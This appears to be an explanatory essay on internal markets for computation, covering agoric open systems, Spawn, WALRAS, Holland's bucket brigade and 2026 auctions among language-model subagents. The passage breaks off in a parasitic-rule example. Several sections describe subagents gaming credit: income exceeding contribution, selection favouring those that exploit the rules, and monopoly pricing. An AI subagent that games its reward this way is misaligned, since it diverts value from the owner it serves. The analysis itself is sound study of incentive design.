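# Internal markets for computation: agoric systems, credit economies, and whether subagents paid by results keep serving the whole

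## What a market inside a computer system is

In an internal market, the parts of one computer system earn credit and spend it on resources or on the right to act. These parts, called subagents, may be if-then rules, ordinary programs or language models with different prompts, and each acts on its own local information. The owner is the person or process whose goal the system is meant to serve. A subagent's wealth is its credit balance, which rises when it earns credit from the task or another subagent and falls when it spends credit.

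A company might run a research assistant made of fifty subagents, some of which search documents while others draft text or check calculations. They all share the same processors, memory and budget of tokens, the units of text by which providers measure and bill language model use. Tokens are a serious expense. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Token Economics for LLM Agents* that weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a platform offering many models, rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026. At each step, the company's system must determine which subagent runs next and how much it may spend.

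Most systems allocate resources and work centrally. An operating system's scheduler divides processor time by fixed rules. In a system of language models, an orchestrator, often a language model itself, breaks up the task, assigns the pieces and handles failures. *MarketBench* (2026) describes this hierarchy as the prevailing pattern, even in newer systems that plan as they go. In *ZEBRA* (2026), for example, a controller divides a fixed sum of money across all the phases of the work before any subagent runs. It does this by solving a knapsack problem, which means finding how to get the most value from a fixed budget.

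A market inside a computer system uses prices to allocate resources among subagents. The owner gives each subagent a starting balance, auctions processor time or the next turn, and pays an outside reward into the market when the task succeeds. A subagent bids when it expects to earn more than the price, so no part of the system needs a list of what each subagent is good at. The owner still writes the rules of the auction and decides which results earn the outside reward.

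*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), which describes a population of prompted language models that bid for turns, gives two reasons for preferring an auction to an orchestrator. An orchestrator is a bottleneck and a single point of failure because all information has to pass through it, and the work of keeping track of subagents grows in proportion to their number. The paper's own design avoids only some of these problems. Each subagent runs a language model at every step to check whether it should bid, so the number of model calls also grows with the population. However, these checks can run in parallel, and no single prompt has to describe all the subagents.

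Computer scientists have tried the idea on and off since the 1960s. *A futures market in computer time* (Sutherland, 1968) described an auction in which the price of computer time moved with demand while more important projects kept better access. Interest in such pricing soon faded. Shneidman, Ng and colleagues (2005), in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems*, attributed this to the schemes' complexity and to the fact that one organisation usually controlled the machine and its users mostly cooperated. In John Holland's bucket brigade (1985), if-then rules paid one another, so that reward travelled back along a chain of rules. *Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) proposed agoric systems, in which programs own computing resources and trade them at prices. The name comes from the Greek *agora*, a meeting and market place. *Spawn*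 (Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues, 1992) was a working market for idle time on networked workstations, and at the end of the decade Eric Baum's Hayek machine used payments between small programs to solve block-stacking puzzles. In 2026, researchers built markets in which the traders are language models. Besides the economy that Qi and colleagues built, these include *Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026), which auctions single reasoning steps to expert models and tools, and *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), in which each agent buys the unfinished task from its predecessor, works on it and sells it on.

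### Hayek's argument about knowledge

Baum named his machine after Friedrich Hayek, the economist whose work also shaped the agoric proposal. Hayek disputed the belief that a central authority could plan a whole economy. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that no single mind ever holds all the relevant information, though he granted that if one did, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of logic. Experts on a planning board might collect the scientific knowledge, but an economy also depends on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine stands idle, which ship is sailing half empty, or which supplier has just failed to deliver. A central office works from statistics, which lump together items that differ in location and quality and so lose the details that matter. Decisions therefore have to go to what he called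 the "man on the spot".

That person is also ignorant of everything beyond his own surroundings, and prices help make up for this. In Hayek's example, the price of tin rises because a new use for it appears or a source of supply disappears. Manufacturers use less tin and switch to substitutes without knowing the cause. The makers of the substitutes then face new demand and adjust in turn, and so on through the economy, with each of them needing to know only a price. Hayek expected these adjustments to go in the right direction, without claiming that the result is perfect, and he noted that the price system works less well as prices become more rigid.

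Caton (2025), in *Hayek and the Machines*, finds that Phil Salin, who had studied economics at the University of California, Los Angeles, appears to have introduced Miller and Drexler to Hayek's work. Miller and Drexler drew a close parallel between his ideas and the development of software. Early programs ran alone on small machines, and one programmer could plan everything. As software grew, programmers learned to give each component private data that no other component could change, which they likened to property rights. Central rules still allocated processor time and memory, although knowledge of which activity deserved them at a given moment was scattered among thousands of programmers and inside their programs. With prices, a program can decide whether to make a product by checking only whether it sells for more than its inputs cost. Such incentives mainly guide programs, since, as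 Miller and Drexler put it, "the goal is not to make software sweat".

The central premise of Hayek's argument is weaker in a system with one owner. Hayek's shipper cannot send everything he knows to a planning board, but an owner can usually read every subagent's memory. The remaining difficulty is reading and comparing it all in time to decide. An orchestrator may well manage this with fifty subagents, but the case for prices is stronger with many thousands working on changing tasks.

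Hayek's traders also have some idea of what things are worth to them, whereas a subagent needs a source for its valuations. Shneidman and colleagues point out that a market is only as accurate as the values behind its bids. In the economy that Qi and colleagues built, each subagent receives its bid when it first enters an auction and never changes it. The economy can therefore adapt to new circumstances only by replacing subagents, which is slower and cruder than the process in the tin example.

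Trading also has overhead. The economist Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why firms exist at all if markets coordinate so well, and the usual answer is that giving instructions inside a firm avoids the costs of negotiating, advertising and accounting. Miller and Drexler accepted that the same applies to software. For small enough transactions, the bookkeeping would outweigh any benefit, and they expected parts of computational markets to be centrally directed. For language models, He and colleagues similarly liken a single multi-agent system to a corporate hierarchy and the wider world of agents to an open market. An internal market thus applies market principles inside something like a firm, and its benefits need to justify the overhead.

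### Three jobs: allocation, credit and selection

Part of that reason is that payments can do more than divide up processor time. They can do three separate jobs.

Allocation determines who gets a scarce resource or the next turn. Credit assignment determines how much credit each earlier step deserves for a later result. When the research assistant delivers a correct report, the reward comes at the end, but a search at the second step may have mattered more than the polishing at the ninth. Selection determines which subagents the system keeps, copies, or deletes.

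Many designs use a market only for allocation, not to decide which participants should be copied. Sutherland's auction did this, and so does the scheme in *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (2025), where users within one organisation trade for quotas of computing capacity. Agora, too, mainly matches reasoning steps to the models that do them best.

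Holland's bucket brigade and the sequential auctions of 2026 also use prices to assign credit. A subagent must sell its unfinished work to the next one, so it earns more when it leaves the task in a state from which others can profit. The sale price serves as its credit, so no supervisor has to look back over the whole chain to work out what each subagent contributed.

The Hayek machine and *Economy of Minds* do all three jobs with the same currency. In the design of Qi and colleagues, the highest bidder among the eligible subagents acts, pays its bid to the subagent that acted before it, and collects any reward its action brings. Between tasks, every subagent can be charged rent. Those with negative wealth are removed, and rich ones are copied with slightly altered prompts. The jobs are easy to separate, though. When the team tests a trained population on new tasks, it switches off payments,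 rent and replacement, so the auction only picks which subagent acts.

It is useful to keep the jobs separate because mistakes in them have different consequences. A bad allocation wastes one step, while a bad assignment of credit distorts the balances that subagents use to bid on later steps. If wealth also determines which subagents are copied, the error passes to new subagents, which start with the prompts that earned the undeserved money.

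Selection also changes what the owner can assume about honesty. Proportional share is a common scheduling method that gives each job a slice of the machine according to its weight. *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets* notes that users who set their own weights have a strong incentive always to ask for the highest, and that an administrator who sets them by hand will be slow and make errors. Charging for weight removes that incentive. A plain subroutine never has it, because it gains nothing from running. But once the owner keeps and copies subagents according to their earnings, those that remain will tend to be the ones that obtain credit by whatever means the rules allow. In a system with one owner, the market therefore creates most of the self-interest it has to manage.

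### Contribution and capture

Whether an internal market serves its owner depends on how closely each subagent's earnings track what it contributes. A subagent's contribution is the system's payoff with it present minus the payoff without it. Suppose the research assistant brings its owner a payoff of 100 on a typical job. If the owner removes one subagent and lets the others use the freed processor time, the payoff falls to 92, so that subagent's contribution is 8.

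Suppose also that this subagent buys unfinished drafts for 50 on average and resells them for 70, which leaves it an income of 20 after its payments. Its capture, the income it receives beyond its contribution, is 20 − 8 = 12. That 12 comes from what other subagents would have earned or from the owner. This can happen without fraud if every draft has to pass through the subagent. If the subagent instead earned only 3, less than its contribution, a scheme that deletes poor subagents might remove it and cost the owner 8 on every job.

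The contributions of individual subagents do not always add up to the contribution of the group. For example, two identical subagents might check the same calculations, with a payoff of 100 if either or both are present and 60 if neither is. Removing one changes nothing, so each contributes 0, but removing both lowers the payoff by 40. Paying each exactly its contribution would be unwise because both would get nothing. If two subagents are instead both essential, so that the payoff is 100 with the pair and 0 if either is missing, each contributes 100, and the owner cannot pay them 200 out of a payoff of 100.

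The Shapley value, a standard tool of game theory, deals with this by averaging what a participant adds over every order in which the participants could join. It gives each checker 20 and each essential subagent 50, and the shares always sum to the total. *ZEBRA* (Hua et al., 2025) applies it to credit assignment and price negotiation among self-interested agents. Finding the plain contribution of each of fifty subagents takes fifty extra runs of every job, and an exact Shapley value requires the payoff of every possible subset, about 10<sup>15</sup> of them. Market income takes almost no computation, which makes it an attractive stand-in for contribution. But an owner who relies on income has usually not made the runs that would expose a gap between the two, so capture can go unnoticed.

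### One owner or many

Capture counts as a fault only when all the subagents exist to serve one goal. In an ordinary market, a trader who buys low and sells high is doing nothing wrong. *IEMAS* (2026) describes a system whose participants have their own interests. Clients with private valuations bid for tasks, autonomous agents with private costs submit asking prices, and an auctioneer matches them. Participants keep their profits, and the designer wants both sides to take part willingly and report their valuations and costs truthfully.

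In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade a "sandbox economy", and they classify these economies by origin and boundary. The origin is intentional if someone builds the economy for a purpose, and emergent if it arises from many separate decisions to deploy agents. The boundary is impermeable if it seals the economy off from the human economy, and permeable if it does not. They worry about economies that are both emergent and permeable, because a crash among agents could spread to the human economy, and they think current trends lead towards this combination.

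An internal market is nearly the opposite, since its owner builds it on purpose and its credit normally buys nothing outside. Ownership is separate from both of the distinctions that Tomašev and colleagues draw. They imagine deliberately built markets in which every user's assistant receives the same amount of currency and bids for shared resources on that user's behalf. Even if such a market is well sealed from the outside economy, its participants serve different people, so fairness between them matters. Fairness between one owner's subagents matters only as far as it affects the work.

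An internal market is never completely sealed off from the outside. Tomašev and colleagues observe that a wholly sealed sandbox would be useless, and in an internal market the outside reward comes in and answers or actions go out. They also raise the possibility that agents could exchange their currency for a computing budget or a budget of actions in the real world. If an owner allows that, the credit a subagent captures has value outside the market's own accounts.

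Shneidman and colleagues list the usual problems with a closed currency: heavy users run out of credit, hoarders reduce the supply, and each newcomer's starting credit adds to inflation. The owner of an internal market has to manage all of these, as a central bank would.

Miller and Drexler wrote mainly with many owners in mind, expecting programs by different authors to trade across networks and earn royalties. They gave only one sentence to the closed case, where the user who pays for the work also owns the machines and the programs. In that case, they wrote, the currency only circulates inside the system. Tracking it takes some computing time, and the currency, "one hopes", supplies information that helps coordinate the rest of the computing.

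## Charging for processor time and memory: agoric open systems

Mark Miller, at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, and Eric Drexler, at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, published the agoric proposal as three papers in one book, *The Ecology of Computation* (1988). "Markets and Computation" makes the general case for markets in computation and describes the foundations a computer would need to support them. "Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management" (Drexler and Miller 1988) gives algorithms for selling processor time and memory. "Comparative Ecology" compares markets with biological and other evolving systems. Agoric, a company where Miller is chief scientist, keeps all three papers online.

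The traders in these papers are objects. An object is any piece of software, from a small routine to a large database, that holds its own data and exchanges messages with other objects. In a system with one owner, every object is a subagent.

### From private data to owned resources

Encapsulation, the programmer's term for the private data that Miller and Drexler compared to property, does not protect processor time or memory. A round-robin scheduler, for example, gives every process an equal turn, so ten processes sharing a processor get 10 per cent of it each. If one of them starts ten copies of itself, it and its copies take eleven turns out of twenty, or 55 per cent, and the other nine drop to 5 per cent each.

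Miller and Drexler proposed that objects should own slices of processor time and blocks of memory and be able to transfer them. A process that starts ten copies of itself then has to buy time for all of them, and it and its customers bear the expense.

Trade in these resources produces prices, which let an object weigh one resource against another. Suppose a stored result saves a calculation that costs 50 credits, and a request for it arrives every ten seconds. Keeping the result in memory is worth 5 credits a second. If the rent is 3 credits a second, the object should keep the result. If demand for memory pushes the rent up to 6, the object should delete the result and recalculate it on request. A general-purpose memory manager can't make this comparison because it has neither the value of the stored result nor a price for memory.

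These markets work only if objects cannot steal each other's money. In *Markets and Computation*, an object can reach another only if it got access from its creator, received access in a message, or created the other object itself. Miller and Drexler saw this as an advantage over human markets, because a computer can make theft impossible, while the law can only punish it afterward.

### A processor auction in which waiting bids rise

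Unlike a bidder in an ordinary auction, a process waiting for processor time cannot follow the price or raise its bid, because it needs the processor to do anything. *Incentive Engineering* compares auctioning processor time to auctioning "wakeup pills to a sleeping crowd". If the price stays above a waiting process's bid, the process never runs.

The solution is for the auction house to raise the bids of waiting processes automatically. Drexler and Miller pictured a building full of escalators that climb at different speeds. A process steps onto one of them with an opening bid and gives the auction house access to an expense account. Its bid then rises at a fixed rate until it wins. At the start of each time slice, the auction house takes these steps:

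1. It compares the leading bids on all the escalators and picks the highest.
2. It checks that the winner's account can cover the bid. If not, the process does not run, and the auction house enters a fixed bid for it equal to the money it has left.
3. It charges the winner the second-highest bid and runs it for one slice.

Drexler and Miller chose the second-price rule because a bidder that pays its own bid gains by guessing what its rivals will offer and bidding slightly more. Under the second-price rule, a bidder only has to work out the most it is willing to pay.

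Suppose three subagents of a research assistant share one processor. The search subagent's bid rises by 5 credits per time slice, the drafter's by 3 and the checker's by 1. Each bid starts at zero and returns to zero after its subagent runs.

| Slice | Search bid | Drafter bid | Checker bid | Runs | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | Search | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 2 | Drafter | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 3 | Search | 3 |
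| 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 | Checker | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 0 | Drafter | 5 |

The checker gets a turn in the fourth slice even though its bid rises most slowly. With a fixed bid of 1 it would never have run, because one of the other two would have bid at least 3 in every slice.

The auction house can guarantee a turn to any process on the fastest escalator by capping opening bids. Once a waiting bid has climbed past the cap, no later bid can get ahead of it, and only a limited number of earlier bids are higher.

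With many bidders, the price of a slice settles near the sum of all the bids' increases during one slice. If ninety subagents raise their bids by 1 credit a slice and ten raise theirs by 5, the price is about 140 credits. A fast bid reaches that level after 28 slices and a slow one after 140, so a subagent's share of the processor is roughly its bid's rate of increase divided by the price. Urgent work also costs more per slice, because a fast-rising bid often wins when prices peak, while a slow one tends to win when they dip.

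Each request carries access to the requester's expense account, and the object that does the work pays for its processor time from that account. To limit the cost, a requester can open a new account with a fixed sum in it.

A rising bid reflects how long a process has waited and how urgent its owner said it was, but not whether the work is still worth the price. Drexler and Miller acknowledged this and described such bidding rules as initial market strategies, a kind of scaffolding that keeps conventional programs running whatever the price. Other objects can use the resulting prices to decide which work to postpone. The prices therefore do little good until some objects forgo resources when they are too expensive.

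### Rent for memory

The owners of memory, whom Drexler and Miller call landlords, rent it out in blocks by auction. A landlord accepts the highest bids first and stops when the next block requested is too big for the space left. The price in that losing bid becomes the rent for everyone in the next period. To limit waste, the landlord caps each request at about 1 per cent of its memory. On a machine with 10 megabytes, the cap would be 100 kilobytes, so no more than that would go unused.

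The system must also decide which objects to keep. Conventional systems use garbage collection, which deletes objects that no running program can still reach. In an agoric system, objects pay rent, and the landlord evicts those that cannot pay. A busy object pays its rent from the fees it earns. An object that others refer to but rarely use charges them a retainer, as a consultant on call would.

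Suppose a drafter and a checker both refer to a dictionary, which refers to a table of word frequencies. The rent is 4 credits a period for the dictionary and 3 for the table. The table charges the dictionary 3, so the dictionary charges its two clients 3.50 each to cover the total of 7. If the checker drops its reference, the drafter pays the full 7. If the drafter then drops its reference too, the dictionary has no income. It soon runs out of money and stops paying the table, and the landlord evicts both.

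Rent also removes a kind of waste that is hard to detect across several machines. Suppose three objects sit on three companies' computers, each referring to the next in a loop, and nothing outside the loop uses them. Each object appears to be in use on its own machine because another object refers to it. Moving all three onto one machine would expose the loop, but the companies may not trust one another with their data. Suppose also that the objects hold 60 credits between them and owe 6 credits of rent per period in total. They can charge one another retainers, but this only moves the same credits around the loop, so the money runs out after ten periods and the landlords evict all three.

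Splitting a retainer equally among clients encourages them to cheat. Four clients who share a fee of 12 pay 3 each. If three of them refer to the object through a middleman, the object counts only two clients and charges the middleman and the fourth client 6 each. The three split the middleman's share and pay 2 each. Any client can also save money by paying nothing and relying on the others to keep the object in memory.

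The dividend algorithm in *Incentive Engineering* therefore treats a retainer as an investment. The object adds a surcharge to every later use and shares the proceeds among its clients in proportion to the retainers they paid. The right surcharge depends on how often the clients will use the object, so the object needs honest forecasts from them. Averaging their forecasts would fail because heavy users would push the surcharge towards zero by claiming to expect unlimited use, and light users would raise their dividends by claiming to expect none.

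Drexler and Miller designed the payments so that a client that misjudges its own use loses money, on average, to those that forecast accurately. They also pointed out that a client can profit by distorting its own forecast if it knows which way the others are wrong. The clients must also trust the object to pay the dividends it owes, because it could keep the money.

The rent system also handles emergencies poorly. An object that cannot pay its rent alerts its clients, which alert their own clients until one of them can pay. If the chain is long, the object may be evicted before the money arrives. Objects can hold reserves as a precaution, but when they refer to one another in a loop, each object's safety margin becomes part of the next one's expenses, and the requests for money can grow exponentially.

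Drexler and Miller accepted that their scheme has far more overhead than ordinary garbage collection. They recommended it for large, long-lived objects, which could use ordinary garbage collection internally. The scheme is also safer where eviction only moves an object to slower storage.

### Business agents and the cost of bargaining

Most objects are too simple to negotiate; a sorting routine, for example, cannot judge suppliers or spot an unfair price. *Markets and Computation* assigns this work to business agents, specialised programs that handle trading for other objects.

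Suppose a program needs a lookup table and expects to read its entries in random order. It tells an agent this, and the agent supplies a suitable design. The agent can also supply a trial table, record how the program uses it, and then replace it with a better one. If memory becomes expensive compared with processor time, the agent can switch to a more compact table. It can even supply a design that did not exist when the program started running.

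An object also needs some way of choosing its agents. If it employed an agent to choose them, it would have to choose that agent too, and so on without end. Miller and Drexler stop the regress by giving each object a fixed selection agent when it is created. Different objects start with different selection agents, and competition tends to eliminate objects whose selection agents choose poorly. A new agent without a reputation can leave a cash bond with a third party to guarantee good service.

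All this bargaining could easily use more computation than it saves. Miller and Drexler mostly proposed reducing the amount of it. Many objects can share one agent and split its overhead. Small objects can combine into larger ones that trade with the outside but work by instruction inside, as firms do. Medium-sized objects can keep accounts without negotiating.

*Incentive Engineering* adds a way of charging very small processes without metering them. Checks take place at random moments, on average once every 1,000 slices, and whichever process is running pays for 1,000 slices at the current price. Most processes therefore run without any bookkeeping. Suppose a process uses 50 of every 1,000 slices and the price is 2 credits. At each check it has a 5 per cent chance of paying 2,000 credits, so it pays 100 credits on average, the same as under full metering.

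Terry Stanley suggested to Miller and Drexler another way to reduce accounting overhead. While the system was busy, it would only collect statistics. Later, when processor time was cheap, it would simulate the same work with full accounting and use the results to make better choices the next day.

Each of these measures saves money by replacing some trade with fixed rules or central direction. Miller and Drexler relied on competition to find the right balance.

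### Spawn

Spawn, which Waldspurger and colleagues built at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, put some of these ideas into practice. Each idle workstation auctioned its next slice of time, often 60 seconds long. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid, or nothing if there was no other bidder.

A large job ran as a tree of tasks. The manager at the top received money at a steady rate and divided it among the managers below, which could divide their shares again. No manager could create or destroy money. The job used more machines when prices were low and fewer when prices were high.

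A job could also mark its own subtasks as friendly, and the auctions then ignored competition between them when setting the price. Without this rule, the subtasks would have bid against one another and raised the price the job paid.

The team tested Spawn on Monte Carlo simulations, which average the results of many independent random trials. On up to nine machines, Spawn completed about 90 per cent as many trials as the same machines could have run without it. The team attributed most of the lost time to diagnostic logging and to loading programs from a single file server. Doubling the time slices to 120 seconds cut the loss to 7.6 per cent.

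Jobs also received processor time roughly in proportion to their funding. In a simulated network of 64 machines, three jobs with funding in the ratio 3:2:1 received time in the ratio 2.95:1.77:1. When the team added an urgent job with 70 per cent of the total funding to a real network of six machines, the job won its first slice of time after about two and a half minutes and then took about 60 per cent of the processor time. Prices settled even in this small market. Money entered at 6 cents a second, so the price on each of the six machines should have been 1 cent a second, and the measured average was 0.98 cents.

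These conditions were favourable, since the trials in a Monte Carlo simulation hardly need to communicate. Human administrators, rather than the market, decided how much money each user received, so the results show that a market can carry out priorities that people have already set. They are much weaker evidence that a market can work out what the priorities should be.

The team also examined a single auction with steadily rising bids, as in Drexler and Miller's escalators. Three bidders received 1, 2 and 3 dollars per auction. The price averaged 6 dollars, the sum of the three rates, but kept swinging between 3 and 8. Over a long run the bidders won slices in the ratio 3.43:2:1, reasonably close to their 3:2:1 funding, but over shorter periods their shares varied widely.

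The team reasoned that if each task's long-run share is proportional to its funding, the system can assign that share directly, without bids. They proposed this rule for later systems because it gives a steadier price and has less overhead. Funding still reflects priorities, but the mechanism is now much more like proportional-share scheduling than an auction.

### Market-oriented programming

Markets can also solve planning problems unrelated to computer resources. Wellman's *A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems* describes WALRAS, a system named after the nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras. The designer specifies the goods, the agents that trade them and how the agents bid. The system then searches for a competitive equilibrium, a set of prices at which supply equals demand for every good and no agent would choose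 differently.

WALRAS runs a separate auction for each good. Each agent reports how much it would buy or sell at every possible price, assuming all other prices stay the same. The auction sets the price at which supply equals demand. When a price changes, agents update any bids that depended on it, and the process repeats until no bid needs updating. Wellman showed that this process converges if the goods are substitutes, meaning that a rise in the price of one never reduces demand for another.

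His example has two shippers, each with 10 units of cargo to move across a network of four locations. Each can send cargo by a shorter or a longer route, and the two longer routes share one link. Each link becomes more expensive as its traffic increases.

In the simplest version, two shippers share the cost of each link in proportion to their use of it. Each sends 2.86 units over the common link, and the total cost is 1,143, compared with 1,136 for the cheapest possible plan. Both overuse the link because each pays only the average cost, which is less than the extra cost its cargo causes.

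Wellman then added a carrier for each link, an agent that sells transport over that link for a profit. The price of the common link rose from 16.3 to 22.1, the shippers sent less cargo over it, and the total cost fell to 1,136. The plan was within 10 per cent of the optimum after 36 rounds of bidding and within 1 per cent after 72.

The saving was about 0.6 per cent, so the example demonstrates a method more than a practical gain. It also shows that someone has to decide where the profits go. The shippers now paid 1,514 in total, including 378 of profit for the carriers, and Wellman returned that profit to them. This is easy in a system with one owner, because all the money is the owner's.

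Each carrier was the only seller on its link and could have charged much more, but Wellman programmed it to treat prices as fixed. He listed this as a serious limitation, along with the assumption that unit costs do not fall as production grows. An owner can program its subagents the same way, but if it then keeps the ones that earn the most, it will favour any carrier that learns to hold back supply and charge more.

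### Why the idea did not spread

Research continued through the 1990s. *Economic Markets as a Means of Open Mobile-Agent Systems* (Bredin, Kotz and Rus, 1999) describes several projects, including POPCORN, a market that gave parallel programs access to idle processors, and Telescript, in which travelling programs carried permits that ran down as the programs used resources. But ordinary programs were never built from parts that pay one another.

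In 1988, Miller and Drexler gave several reasons in *Markets and Computation* why agoric systems did not yet exist. Better programming tools had let small groups of people who trusted one another write larger and larger programs, so there was little need for trade. The bookkeeping was not worthwhile in small systems. Academic programmers were also rewarded for useful software through their reputations. Miller and Drexler expected the case for markets to strengthen as systems grew and as automated programming systems with a limited ability to plan began to write software.

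Monopoly is a more basic problem. It is efficient to keep only one copy of a large lookup table, but that copy is then the only seller. Suppose a lookup costs the table 1 credit to perform, one subagent would pay up to 10 for it, and another would pay up to 4. At a price of 4, the table sells two lookups and makes a profit of 6. At a price of 10, it sells one and makes 9. A table that maximises its profit will charge 10, and the second subagent will go without or waste memory on a private copy. The system loses the 3 credits it would have gained by serving that subagent. A programmer who notices this would merge the table with its customers. The merged program may be the only supplier of something else, which is a reason to merge again, and repeated merging leaves no market.

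Ronald Coase's account of firms suggests where the merging should stop. Giving instructions saves the cost of bargaining, but it becomes more costly as a firm grows. A firm should therefore stop expanding when directing another activity would cost more than buying what that activity produces.

Software can grow very large before it reaches that point. Subroutines do not usually have competing interests for prices to settle, and the programmer can measure directly how much memory and processor time each part uses. Hardware has become cheap compared with programmers' time, so a complicated market that saves a little processor time is seldom worth building. Trading also adds security risks, because any program that holds money becomes a target. Spawn, for example, had no protection against users who forged its currency.

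Internal prices can cause waste. If an organisation charges its departments a fixed rent for rooms, a department might decide that a room isn't worth the rent, and the room would stand empty even though nobody else wanted it. Supporters of markets would reply that the rent should have fallen. This is a sound argument for auctions, and Spawn's auctions did charge nothing when a slice had only one bidder. But the system then has to keep running auctions, which is overhead that a fixed rent avoids.

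Researchers have also proposed answers to the monopoly problem. In *Incentive Engineering*, objects charge only their own costs by default, so the lookup table would charge 1 credit and serve both subagents. Bredin and colleagues recommended regulating monopolies or avoiding the conditions that create them. These measures work if the owner can set the rules and the subagents follow them. But prices that only cover costs leave no profit, so the owner can't use profit to tell which subagents are worth keeping.

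Bredin and colleagues argued that markets are most needed between different owners, because a computer's owner has little reason to run a stranger's program for free. Computing has moved in this direction. Cloud providers bill customers for processor time and memory in very small units, while programmers still mostly control what happens inside each program.

The costs are different when the subagents are language models, because each call to a model is expensive and recording a payment or comparing a few bids adds little to it. Models and tools that do similar jobs also vary in price and reliability, which is why Zhou and colleagues built their auction. Market power remains a problem. In an artificial test, *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* found that the market failed when one step in the chain had no competition.

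## Passing payment back along a chain of rules: the bucket brigade

In Spawn and the agoric designs, someone had already decided what each job was worth, and the market allocated computing resources accordingly. But often nobody knows what the steps inside a job are worth. A chess game, for example, is seldom lost on the last move before checkmate, and the mistake may have come twenty moves earlier. Holland's bucket brigade addresses this problem, called credit assignment, by making each step pay the step before it.

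### Rules, messages and breeding

Holland designed the bucket brigade for classifier systems, which are programs made of if-then rules that learn from rewards. Bull's *Learning Classifier Systems* dates the idea of such systems to 1976 and the first working one, which Holland built with Judith Reitman, to 1978. Each rule is a subagent, though a far simpler one than a prompted language model. Its condition is a string of 0s, 1s and # signs, where # matches either digit, so 1#1 matches both 101 and 111.

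The rules communicate through a shared list of messages, which are strings of 0s and 1s. Some messages come from sensors and describe the outside world. A rule whose condition matches a message may post its own message, which can trigger other rules or cause an action, such as a step in a maze.

A rule's strength, Holland's word for its wealth, affects whether it acts and whether it breeds. From time to time the program runs a genetic algorithm, a search method that Holland modelled on natural selection. It picks parents at random, favouring strong rules, then splices their strings together and changes a few symbols. The offspring replace existing rules, usually weak ones. The owner wants a set of rules that handle the task together, so one excellent rule is not enough.

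Bull credits David Goldberg with the first practical use, in 1983. His system had 60 rules and room for five messages, and it had to control the flow into a simulated gas pipeline and detect leaks. It became an effective controller after about 1,000 simulated days.

### How the payments work

Holland, in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, gave the bid of a matching rule as

b = c × r × s

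where s is the rule's strength and c is a constant well below 1, such as 1/8. The remaining factor, r, is the rule's specificity. Holland counted the positions in the condition that are not #, while Bull uses their share of the whole condition, which keeps the bid below the rule's strength. With c at 1/8, a rule with the condition 1#1 and a strength of 240 would bid 1/8 × 2/3 × 240 = 20. Specific rules bid more because Holland assumed that a rule requiring more information is more likely to suit the situation.

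The highest-bidding rules post their messages, and each pays its bid to its suppliers, the rules that posted the messages it responded to. If there are several suppliers, they split the payment equally. On the next step, a rule that posted a message may become a supplier and collect payments from the rules that respond to it. When a reward arrives from outside, all the rules active at that moment share it equally.

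Holland compared each rule to a middleman, who survives by collecting at least as much from customers as he pays suppliers. The outside world is the final customer. Each rule deals only with its immediate neighbours, so the program needs no record of the whole chain.

Suppose three rules, A, B and C, always fire in that order. Each starts with a strength of 100 and bids one tenth of its strength, and C's action earns an outside reward of 60. A responds to a message from the sensors, so no rule receives its bid, which leaves the system.

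| After run | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 100 | 105 | 195 |
| 3 | 100.5 | 114 | 235.5 |
| 10 | 135 | 232 | 426 |
| 30 | 394 | 508 | 579 |
| Eventually | 600 | 600 | 600 |

In the first run, C pays 10 and earns 60. B pays 10 to A and receives 10 from C, so its strength does not change. In the second run, C bids 15 because it is now stronger, and B gains 5. A first gains in the third run, by half a credit. A reward therefore takes about as many runs to reach a rule as there are steps between that rule and the reward.

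Most of the credit moves much more slowly. C gets halfway from 100 to 600 after 7 runs, B after 17 and A after 27. With a bid of one tenth, each extra step back along the chain adds about ten runs.

At a strength of 600, each rule pays 60 and receives 60, so their strengths stop changing. Grefenstette proved in *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms* (1988) that once any chain settles, all its rules have equal strength, and so they all make zero profit. An owner who wants to know which rules matter therefore has to look at strength, which has become a forecast of the next payment, here scaled up by ten.

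Holland's answer to the delay relies on rules that stay active for many steps because their conditions match something that does not change during an activity. In his example, a plan for going home, the details vary with where the car is parked and which errands remain, but a general "going home" rule stays active throughout. That rule shares in the reward on arrival. The next time the plan starts, the "going home" rule responds to the rule that began the plan and pays it a larger bid, so credit reaches the start of the sequence in one repetition.

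This shortcut works by paying a rule for being active when the reward arrives, even if the rule didn't help. Holland expected the genetic algorithm to attach more detailed rules to these general ones. But Grefenstette noted that classifier systems in earlier studies had trouble with long chains unless researchers added specially designed bridging rules.

### Defaults and exceptions

Holland also expected the bidding to organise rules into defaults and exceptions. Suppose a system earns 60 for every document it translates correctly. A general rule sends all documents to the English translator and loses money on the French ones, because it pays its bid and receives little in return. Then a more specific rule appears, which sends documents marked as French to the French translator. It bids more because it is more specific, so it wins whenever a French document arrives. The general rule no longer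 acts on those documents or pays for them, so both rules do better.

The exception loses its advantage in the auction once strengths reach a steady state. Both rules now earn 60 whenever they act, and a rule's strength stops changing only when its bid equals its income, so both bids settle at 60. If c is 1/8, the exception's specificity is 1 and the general rule's is 1/2, the exception settles at a strength of 480 and the general rule at 960. The genetic algorithm will then copy the general rule about twice as often as the exception. Classifier systems had persistent difficulty with default hierarchies and long chains, and researchers tried many modifications to deal with these problems.

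### A rule that collects bids without setting the stage

Holland considered whether a rule might extract payments from another without doing anything useful. He imagined a rule that acts only when the outside world is in the right state and another rule has sent a certain message.

Suppose a rule makes a robot pick up food when the robot is beside the food and a message reporting its arrival has been posted. Another rule, the stage-setter, moves the robot to the food and posts the message. A parasitic rule posts the same message wherever the robot is, without moving it.

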